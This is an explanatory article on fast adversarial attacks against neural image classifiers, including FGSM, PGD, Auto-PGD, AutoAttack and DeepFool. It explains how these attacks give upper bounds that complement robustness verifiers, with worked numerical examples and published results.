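# Fast adversarial attacks on image classifiers and their role in robustness verification

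## What do attacking, certifying and verifying an image classifier mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures. A very small change to the pixels of a correctly classified picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make the network return a wrong label. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and an attack is an algorithm that searches for one. Fast attacks need only a few passes through the network per picture.

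A robustness verifier is a program that tries either to prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given picture or to find one. An attack only tries to find one. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, since anyone can run the network on the changed picture and check the label, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have missed one.

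### Scores, margins and gradients

A computer stores a colour image as a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Researchers usually divide these by 255, so every value lies between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, appears throughout this literature. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, so each one is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

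The classifier is a function f from such a point x to a list of scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Write f(x, j) for the score of class j, and y for the correct class. The margin is then

m(x) = f(x, y) − max f(x, j), with the maximum over all classes j other than y.

If a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 2.9 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.2. If a change to the pixels moves the two scores to 3.0 and 3.3, the margin becomes −0.3, and a negative margin means the classifier misclassifies the image, in this case as "dog".

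The gradient of the margin with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 rates, one for each value in the image, giving how fast the margin rises or falls as that value changes slightly. Backpropagation computes all of them in a single backward pass. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed, whereas an attack changes the image and leaves the weights alone.

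Computing this gradient requires full access to the network's weights and architecture, and the fast attacks that matter for verification assume this access. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) treat this "white-box" attacker as the strongest kind, which is the right one to assume when the aim is a guarantee against every attacker. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) remark in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the word "attack" is a convenience and that the mathematics does not require an enemy with intent.

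### What counts as a small change

The perturbation limit, written ε, is the largest change allowed under a chosen measure. The most common measure is the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single color value in the image. With ε = 8/255, a standard setting for CIFAR-10, a red value of 120 out of 255 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image can also change by up to 8 at the same time.

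The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Changing one colour value by 8/255 and changing all 3,072 by 8/255 give the same L∞ norm, but the L2 norms are about 0.03 and 1.74. An L2 limit of 1 would let one colour value change from 0 to 255, or let every value in the image shift by about four and a half steps on that scale. Because the two norms allow such different changes, a robustness figure is close to meaningless unless the norm is given.

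One way to choose ε is from the precision of the image format, as in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not change its answer when every value changes by less than that. Larger limits rest on human judgement. The same paper allows changes of 0.25 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, because people can still read the digits easily.

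A classifier is locally robust at an image x, for a limit ε, if it gives every input within ε of x the same label as x. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why verification settled on this property. Ideally an image classifier would agree with a human observer, but nobody can write that as a formula, so the classifier has no specification in the usual sense. It is possible, however, to specify that the label should stay constant in a region where every picture plainly shows the same thing. Local robustness concerns only the decision at one image, so it does not describe the classifier's average behaviour.

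It doesn't guarantee correctness either. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can be locally robust at an image it misclassifies, in which case a proof guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The usual accuracy figures therefore count an image only if the classifier labels it correctly to begin with.

The boundary distance of an image is the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. The classifier is locally robust at ε around the image exactly when this distance is greater than ε.

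### Where the search began

The idea of computing such inputs came from computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) treated evasion as an optimisation problem. The paper first demonstrated its method on handwritten digits, but its main target was a detector of malicious PDF files. The detector assigns each file a number that is positive for malware. The attack repeatedly changes the input in the direction that lowers this number fastest. If a step goes beyond the maximum allowed distance from the original, the attack moves the point back to that distance. The method worked against support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks. Biggio and colleagues also noticed that the descent can stop at a flat spot where the number is still positive, so that the attack fails.

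Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Given an image x and a wrong label l, they sought the change r with the smallest L2 length such that the network labels x + r as l and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the length of r and the network's loss for the label l (a number that falls as the network becomes more confident in l). They repeated the minimisation with different weightings to find a short change that still produced the label l. They did each minimisation with L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients.

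It worked on every image and every network they tried. For AlexNet, the leading photograph classifier of the time, 64 randomly chosen examples had an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the network labelled the altered pictures as ostriches. On MNIST, the attack made one small network misclassify every image with an average distortion of 0.058. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on 5% of the images, so testing with random noise would have made that network look nearly robust.

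Szegedy and colleagues found that mixing adversarial examples into the training data brought a small MNIST network's test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with ordinary regularisation. But the weights change throughout training, so the examples need constant replacement, and each replacement required another round of L-BFGS. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, calls this search time-consuming and impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues say training on adversarial examples had not caught on because of the computation this optimisation required, and they replaced it with a single gradient step.

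### Bounds from above and from below

If an attack finds a differently labelled input at distance 0.9 from an image, the boundary distance is at most 0.9. It may be much less, because a closer such input may exist in a direction the attack never tried. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the boundary distance. A certificate is a proof that the classifier is locally robust at an image up to a stated distance, so it gives a lower bound.

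For a linear classifier with two classes, the two bounds can meet without any search. If the sign of the score w·x + b decides the class, the L2 distance to the boundary is exactly |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. Deep networks have no such formula, but one simple certificate has a similar form. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, an input change of length d moves the vector of scores by at most L·d. In the L2 norm, the classifier's answer therefore cannot change within a distance of m(x) / (√2 · L), where m(x) is the margin of a correctly classified image x. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, this certifies a radius of 0.35.

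But an ordinary network's known cap tends to be enormous. Szegedy and colleagues computed one for each of AlexNet's eight main layers and got values between 2.75 and 11. Their product, ignoring the normalisation layers, is roughly 790,000. With that cap, a margin of 10 would certify an L2 radius of about 0.000009, several hundred times smaller than one step in one colour value. The certificate would be valid but too small to be useful. It wouldn't imply that adversarial examples exist just outside that radius. Szegedy and colleagues note that small caps rule out adversarial examples, but large caps don't show that any exist. A weak certificate, like a failed attack, therefore leaves open whether the network is robust.

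So a network can be robust even if nobody can prove it, and a network that is easy to certify can still be fragile. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which is trivial to certify but has small certificates if its margins are small.

When ε is fixed, attacks and verifiers also bound the worst-case margin, which is the smallest value of m over all inputs within ε. An attack evaluates the margin at particular inputs, so the lowest value it finds is an upper bound on the worst case. A verifier computes a lower bound that holds over the whole region. The property is false if the upper bound is negative and true if the lower bound is positive. If the upper bound is positive and the lower bound is negative, the image remains undecided.

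*SDP-CROWN* (2025), which introduces a verification method for L2 limits, compares the upper and lower bounds on one MNIST network and two CIFAR-10 networks as the limit grows. The upper bound comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the permitted region after each. The comparison is only of interest at limits where this upper bound is positive, because beyond them there is no robustness to prove. Within that range, the lower bound depends heavily on the verifier. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the lower bound from α-CROWN, an established method, fell rapidly, and the new method closed much of the gap to the upper bound.

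### When an answer is final

A sound verifier never certifies a property that is false. Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample in every case. A counterexample is an input that violates the property (for local robustness, an adversarial example). An incomplete verifier can also return "unknown", which may mean that the network is not robust or that the verifier's approximation is too coarse to prove a true property. Some methods relax soundness slightly and issue certificates that hold with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

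Attacks can likewise be heuristic or exact. A heuristic attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, while an exact attack always finds one if it exists. The fast attacks are all heuristic. As Li and colleagues observe, an exact attack would be a complete verifier, because its failure to find an adversarial example would prove that none exists.

Such a search is possible in principle because pixel values are whole numbers, so a limit of 8/255 leaves at most 17 options for each colour value and a finite number of images to check. For a CIFAR-10 image, that number can reach 17 to the power 3,072, which has 3,780 digits. Huang and colleagues built a tool that searches discretised regions exhaustively for a chosen family of changes, working through the network layer by layer to keep the task manageable. Finding a misclassification falsifies the property, and finishing the search without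 one verifies it. Complete verification is slow because the problem is NP-complete for standard networks, which is why incomplete verifiers exist.

### Counting over a test set

Papers usually report these results as percentages of a set of test images. Imagine 100 images and one fixed limit. A verifier proves that the network is correct and locally robust at 40 of them. An attack breaks 45, counting those that the network gets wrong with no change at all. The remaining 15 have withstood the attack, but the verifier has no proof for them. Certified accuracy is 40%. Attacked accuracy, the share that survives the attack, is 55%. True robust accuracy, the share at which the network really is correct and locally robust, lies somewhere from 40% to 55%:

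certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

A stronger attack can only lower the upper limit on robust accuracy, and a stronger verifier can only raise the lower limit, but neither changes the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an MNIST example in which the upper limit is 48%. One incomplete verifier certified 22% of the images. Running a faster verifier first, and the slower one only where needed, raised the certified share to 36% and cut the time from 156 minutes to 72. The original 22% therefore understated the network's robust accuracy by at least 14 percentage points.

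Sometimes the interval shrinks to a single value. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used a complete verifier and, for two of its networks, obtained either a certificate or an adversarial example for every test image at every limit tested, so the true robust accuracy of those networks on the test set is known at those limits.

More often the width of the interval depends on how the network was trained. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be easier to verify. It labels 53.69% of unaltered images correctly. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, 36.69% of images survive AutoAttack (a standard battery of attacks) and a verifier certifies 35.84%, so the true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The network that served as its teacher, which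 was trained on adversarial examples alone, scores higher on unaltered images (73.55%) and under AutoAttack (41.99%). Its certified accuracy is about zero, an estimate based on the first ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two, but these measurements only place its true robust accuracy between about zero and 42%.

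## How does a gradient lead to an adversarial example?

The L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues computes many gradients for every image it attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one gradient is often enough. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as linear close to the image, finds the best attack on that linear approximation, and uses it on the real network. Stronger attacks repeat this step and differ mainly in how far they move the image each time and which quantity they are designed to increase.

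### One step

Write J(x) for the network's loss for the correct class, which the attack tries to raise, and g for the gradient of J with respect to the image x. For a small change r,

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g·r,

where g·r is the sum of g₁r₁, g₂r₂ and so on over all the colour values. J(x) stays the same whatever the attack does, so the attack needs the r that makes g·r as large as possible while no rᵢ exceeds ε in size. The L∞ limit applies to each value separately, which lets the attack choose each rᵢ on its own. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where gᵢ is negative the best choice is −ε. The result is

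x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

and the linear approximation predicts that the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. Even a colour value with a tiny gradient moves by the full ε, since moving it uses up nothing that another value could have had.

An L2 limit works differently, because it caps the length of the whole change and a large move in one value leaves less for the others. Among all vectors of length ε, the one that points the same way as g has the largest product with it, so the L2 version is

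x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂,

with a predicted rise of ε times the length of g. Values with large gradients now move far and the rest barely move. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) treats both formulas as cases of one rule, in which the attack steps in the steepest direction for the chosen norm.

Either version needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. A second forward pass checks whether the label has changed. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) calls FGSM the "fast" method because it doesn't iterate.

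For example, a linear classifier with two pixels might have the margin m(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. At the image (0.6, 0.4), the margin is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and its gradient is (2, −1). To lower the margin, the attack subtracts ε from the first pixel and adds ε to the second, which reduces the margin by 2ε + ε = 3ε. With ε = 0.1, the margin reaches zero at (0.5, 0.5). Under the L2 norm, the closest point on the boundary is (0.48, 0.46), about 0.134 away. Reaching it changes the first pixel twice as much as the second, in proportion to the gradient.

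At ε = 0.05 the same L∞ step leaves a margin of 0.15, and no other change within the limit can lower it further. FGSM is therefore an exact attack on this classifier, so if it fails, the classifier is locally robust. This guarantee does not extend to nonlinear networks. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about exactness for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. They trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

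### Why small changes add up

With only two pixels, the changes must be large. Real images have far more values, and under the L∞ norm each one can change by up to ε. If a linear score has n weights with a mean absolute value of a, the largest possible shift is ε·a·n. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, changing one pixel shifts the score by about 0.001, while changing all 784 shifts it by 0.784. With the same weights, a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, allows a shift of 0.96 at ε = 8/255.

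Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has size 0.01 and each of the 784 pixels moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel. The shift averages zero, and its typical size is about 0.028, which is 1/28 of the shift the attack produces.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this also explains adversarial examples in deep networks, which earlier accounts had attributed to extreme nonlinearity. They argued that designers choose components such as ReLUs, units that pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise, because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and that this near-linearity also makes the networks easy to attack. Their main evidence was the success of FGSM. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier, whose scores are linear in the pixels, misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper maxout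 network, built from units that output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%, but the data were preprocessed and had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε is not comparable with 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, gave an image by altering each value by 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixels to real numbers.

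The numbers fit the linear account fairly well. But on roughly one MNIST image in ten, the single step failed against the deeper network.

### Taking smaller steps

FGSM can miss adversarial examples even when the image has only one pixel. Suppose the margin is m(x) = |x − 0.56| − 0.02, a function that two ReLUs can compute. The image is x = 0.5, where the margin is 0.04, and ε is 0.1. Every x between 0.54 and 0.58 is an adversarial example. At 0.5 the margin falls as x rises, so FGSM moves up by the full 0.1, skips that whole interval, and lands at 0.6, where the margin is 0.02. Steps of 0.025 lead first to 0.525, where the margin is 0.015, and then to an adversarial example at 0.55, where the margin is −0.01.

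*Adversarial examples in the physical world* introduced this repair as the basic iterative method, also known as iterative FGSM. It starts at the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(g(xₜ))),

where α is a step size smaller than ε and g(xₜ) is a fresh gradient at the current point. After each step, clipping moves any value that has gone too far back to the nearest permitted one. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) writes the rule out for pixel values from 0 to 255: a value may rise to the smaller of 255 and its original plus ε, and fall to the larger of 0 and its original minus ε. With ε = 8, a value that began at 250 stays between 242 and 255. Without the limits at 0 and 255, the attack could return something that isn't an image.

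The original version changed each value by 1 per step and ran just long enough to reach the edge of the permitted region. The object-detection paper used 20 steps of size 10. Both papers describe these settings as heuristic.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the iterated attack the standard test by treating it as an ordinary optimisation problem of maximising the loss over all permitted images. The textbook method for this is projected gradient descent (PGD). The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss goes up. For the L∞ norm, the algorithm runs as follows.

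1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result onto the permitted region, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted point.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then restart from a new random point if the budget allows.

For the L∞ norm, projection is the clipping described above. For the L2 norm, step 3 moves a distance α along the gradient, and projection shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε while keeping its direction. If ε is 1 and the change has length 1.5, the attack multiplies it by two thirds. Clipping the pixels to between 0 and 1 afterwards keeps the change within ε, because it cannot move any pixel further from its original value.

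*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains why PGD needs the projection, while some earlier attacks hardly need it. An attack that starts at the image and takes T steps of size ε/T cannot leave the L∞ region, but PGD can, because it starts at a different point and may use any step size.

Random starts matter because different starting points lead uphill to different places. In the one-pixel example, a random start between 0.4 and 0.6 followed by one step of 0.1 has a 20% chance of ending among the adversarial examples, whereas the same step from the original image always misses them. Ten independent tries have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A random start followed by a single gradient step is called randomised FGSM, and each try needs no more gradients than FGSM. A random start also helps when the gradient at the original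 image is misleading. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that a random start helped prevent masked gradients in networks trained on one-step attacks.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters on a real network by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five example images. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the region would be, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find significantly better points than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

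### Momentum

The sign of a gradient can flip from one step to the next, and then the attack spends its steps moving back and forth. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) replaced the current gradient with a running total of past ones. In the notation of *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), slightly adapted, the update is

vₜ₊₁ = μ · vₜ + g(xₜ) / ‖g(xₜ)‖₁
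xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(vₜ₊₁)).

Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, stops one step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how strongly old gradients count. With μ = 0, the method is the basic iterative method. With μ = 1, a pixel whose scaled gradient is 0.004 at one step and −0.001 at the next has a total of 0.003, so its value keeps increasing instead of decreasing at the second step.

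Momentum was added to the iterative method partly to make adversarial examples that also fool networks other than the one under attack. It is useful for verification because it can carry the search past a poor local maximum. Jaeckle and Kumar (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks*, say that momentum significantly improves on the plain iterative method.

### How far to move at each step

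The user chooses the step size in PGD. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, where ε was 0.3, and 7 steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, where ε was 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, the permitted range for each value is up to 16 wide, and seven steps can move a value by at most 14.

A poorly chosen step size can make the attack fail however long it runs. With a fixed step of 0.1 in the one-pixel example, the search goes from 0.5 to 0.6, finds that the margin now falls in the other direction, and returns to 0.5. It then repeats these two steps, so more iterations don't help. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) describe iterative attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to step size. They drew the step size at random and got better results than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation.

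*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region, and halves it when progress stalls. The user sets only the number of iterations.

The algorithm reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and the gaps then shrink, so a run of 100 iterations has checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

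- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search restarts from the best point it has found. It searches widely at first, then closely around its best candidate. A larger budget lengthens the wide phase, so the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run can differ from a 100-iteration run. Each update also includes some momentum, combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move.

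In the one-pixel case, ignoring momentum, the first step of 0.2 overshoots, and projection puts the point at 0.6. The search then swings between 0.4 and 0.6. At most about half of its steps bring an improvement, so the rule cuts the step to 0.1 at the first checkpoint. The search continues from 0.6, the best point so far, but again makes no progress. The next cut reduces the step to 0.05, which moves the point from 0.6 to 0.55, where the margin is negative.

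Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD plus momentum on four robustly trained networks, running the latter for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes. Auto-PGD reached the highest loss on every network, even with far fewer iterations, while the fixed-step runs levelled off at lower losses whatever the step size. In a wider comparison on 43 networks, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 to 37 of them, depending on the loss function. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where a very large fixed step worked best.

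### What to increase

The usual choice of loss is cross-entropy, because networks train on it. The network turns its scores into probabilities, with the probability of class j proportional to e raised to the power f(x, j), and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability p of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

(p − 1) · ∇f(x, y) + the sum over wrong classes i of pᵢ · ∇f(x, i).

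When the network is nearly certain, p is close to 1 and every pᵢ is close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to zero. A small gradient does not harm the L∞ attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. But if the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, the attack has no signs to use.

If a network scores an image 4.1 for "cat" and 2.9 for "dog", and we ignore the other classes, the probability of "cat" is 0.77. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answer for any image, because the highest score is still the highest. But the probability of "dog" drops to about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so an attack that uses it has no direction to follow, even though the same adversarial examples still exist.

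Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 classifier with nearly this problem. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and PGD had little effect on it. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made the same attack much more effective.

An attack can instead lower the margin directly by raising the margin loss, −m(x). The gradient of this loss contains no probabilities that can shrink to zero. Researchers often call it the CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Jaeckle and Kumar use a version that fixes one wrong class in advance and increases its score relative to the correct one. Such a "targeted" attack tests whether that particular class can overtake the correct one.

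Margins still grow and shrink when someone rescales the scores, and in extreme cases that can cause rounding trouble too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by a second difference of scores. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is, for a correctly classified image,

DLR = −(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest).

If the correct class scores 4.1 and the next two classes score 2.9 and 1.1, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is (2.9 − 4.1)/(4.1 − 1.1) = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss. It reaches zero when the top two scores tie.

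On average over the 43 networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. After the most successful fixed-step PGD attack, the networks still classified 54.84% of images correctly with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Switching from that PGD to Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered accuracy by about one to two more percentage points. DLR failed badly less often than the plain margin loss, which was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some networks and never more than 5 points better.

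Cross-entropy isn't always the weaker choice, so a careful attacker tries both losses. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD, 20 steps with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 45.8%, while 30 steps with the margin loss reduced it to 46.8%.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built that caution into a fixed procedure. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image, and one success is enough to count the image as broken:

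- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations and without restarts;
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, for 100 iterations against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores;
- FAB, an attack that looks for the nearest misclassified input rather than the highest loss, with the same nine targets;
- Square Attack, a random search that looks only at the network's scores and tries up to 5,000 changed images.

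The settings are the same for all datasets, norms and networks, so users don't have to tune them and can't weaken the test by tuning them badly. The nine targets cover every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the most likely wrong classes on larger datasets.

The attacks fail on different networks, and even on a single network they can succeed on different images. One classifier from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* shows both effects. Its reported accuracy under attack was 58.6%. Accuracy was similar under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, at 59.09%, and higher under Square Attack, at 64.22%, but it fell to 33.61% under the targeted DLR attack and 31.19% under FAB. The classifier withstood all four attacks on 29.35% of images, about half the reported figure.

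Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. Accuracy was lower than in the original evaluation for all but one network, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. For the one exception, the difference was 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Targeted DLR was the most dependable component, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind on one. On MNIST, Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four, although it uses no gradient. The conjecture about PGD by Mądry and colleagues covers only attacks that rely on gradients, so this result doesn't contradict it.

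AutoAttack is still widely used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Croce and Hein presented it as the minimum test for a new defence. A longer search can still find adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists one network with 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a further evaluation that gave Square Attack 30 restarts.

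### What the extra computation buys

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks, counts forward and backward passes instead of iterations, because an iteration takes more computation in some attacks than in others. Auto-PGD needs two passes per iteration. FAB needs three, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). An image that survives all of AutoAttack therefore takes about 9,700 passes, over half of them from Square Attack. FGSM computes its change to the image in two passes, while PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts takes 2,000.

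Mądry and colleagues measured what such budgets achieve against a network they had trained to resist PGD on MNIST, with ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

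The first gradient step lowers accuracy by 3.2 points, and the other 1,999 lower it by 6.3 more. Stopping after FGSM would miss two thirds of the errors that the longest attack could cause, and there is no sign in the table that accuracy has stopped falling. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, the first step caused most of the drop, from 87.3% to 56.1%, and accuracy was 45.8% after twenty steps.

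Networks without any defence are much easier to attack. The same MNIST architecture, trained in the ordinary way, classified 99.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single FGSM step. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, includes one ordinary classifier for comparison. Its accuracy is 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 8/255. An older version of the site gives the same 0.0% result for an L2 limit of 0.5. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which cannot be lower than zero, so the network's robust accuracy on those test images is known at both limits, to the precision of the published figures, without a verifier.

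## How do fast attacks look for the nearest adversarial example?

An attack with a fixed limit gives a yes-or-no result for each image at that limit. The ordinary classifier's 0.0% at 8/255, for example, leaves open whether 1/255 would have been enough. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so its result for each image is a distance. In symbols, it tries to

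minimise ‖r‖ subject to m(x + r) < 0,

with every value of x + r between 0 and 1. PGD has the two the other way round, with the size as the constraint and the error as the goal.

### Attacked accuracy at every limit

Suppose a minimum-norm attack runs on five images. The classifier gets one wrong without any change, so that image's distance is 0, and the attack finds adversarial examples for the others at L∞ distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. Attacked accuracy at a limit ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε, so it is 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 0.015 and 20% at 0.04. The same distances give the accuracy at any other limit, while PGD would need a new run for each one.

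Because these distances are upper bounds, the curve of attacked accuracy lies on or above the curve of true robust accuracy at every distance limit. A weak minimum-norm attack often still finds an adversarial example, but one farther away than necessary, which makes the network look more robust than it is. If the attack finds no adversarial example, researchers usually record the distance as infinite and count the image as robust at every limit.

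Comparing two networks at a single limit can also mislead, because their curves can cross. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured 20 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they moved the limit away from RobustBench's standard value, nearly every network changed rank. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places.

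### A constraint without a simple projection

PGD can always project an image back into its permitted region, because that region depends only on the size of the change. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the minimum-norm problem has no such simple projection, because its constraint is on the network's prediction. Projecting the image onto the set of misclassified inputs would mean finding the nearest such input, which is the original problem.

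Plain gradient descent doesn't help either. The search starts at r = 0, where the length is already at its minimum, so descent on the length never moves. Descent on the margin leads towards an error, but not necessarily a close one. The attacks below all combine the two aims, and they differ mainly in their rules for when to lengthen the perturbation to lower the margin and when to shorten it again.

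### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the linear case, where the nearest point on the boundary has a formula. If g is the gradient of the margin, the shortest L2 change that brings the margin to zero is

r = −m(x) · g / ‖g‖₂².

For the two-pixel classifier m(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 at (0.6, 0.4), the change is −0.06 times the gradient (2, −1), or (−0.12, 0.06). This single step of length 0.134 reaches the closest point on the boundary, (0.48, 0.46).

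A deep network isn't linear, so DeepFool applies the formula to a linear approximation of the network, moves to the resulting point, and approximates again there. With more than two classes, each round runs as follows.

1. For each wrong class, compute how far its score lies below that of the original class, and the gradient of this gap.
2. Divide the gap by the length of its gradient. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that class.
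3. Step to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise repeat from the new point.

The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the score gap by the length of that gap's gradient. If "cat" leads "dog" by 1.2 and "truck" by 3.0, and the gradients have lengths 2 and 10, the estimated distances are 0.6 and 0.3, so DeepFool moves the image toward the "truck" boundary.

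When the margin is curved, DeepFool's steps shrink as the point nears the boundary. For m(x) = x² − 0.16 and a one-pixel image at 0.8, the boundary is at 0.4, and the successive points are 0.5, 0.41 and 0.4001. Because the search tends to end on the boundary instead of beyond it, DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02, which moves this point to 0.392 and makes the margin negative. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors note that for two classes the procedure is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

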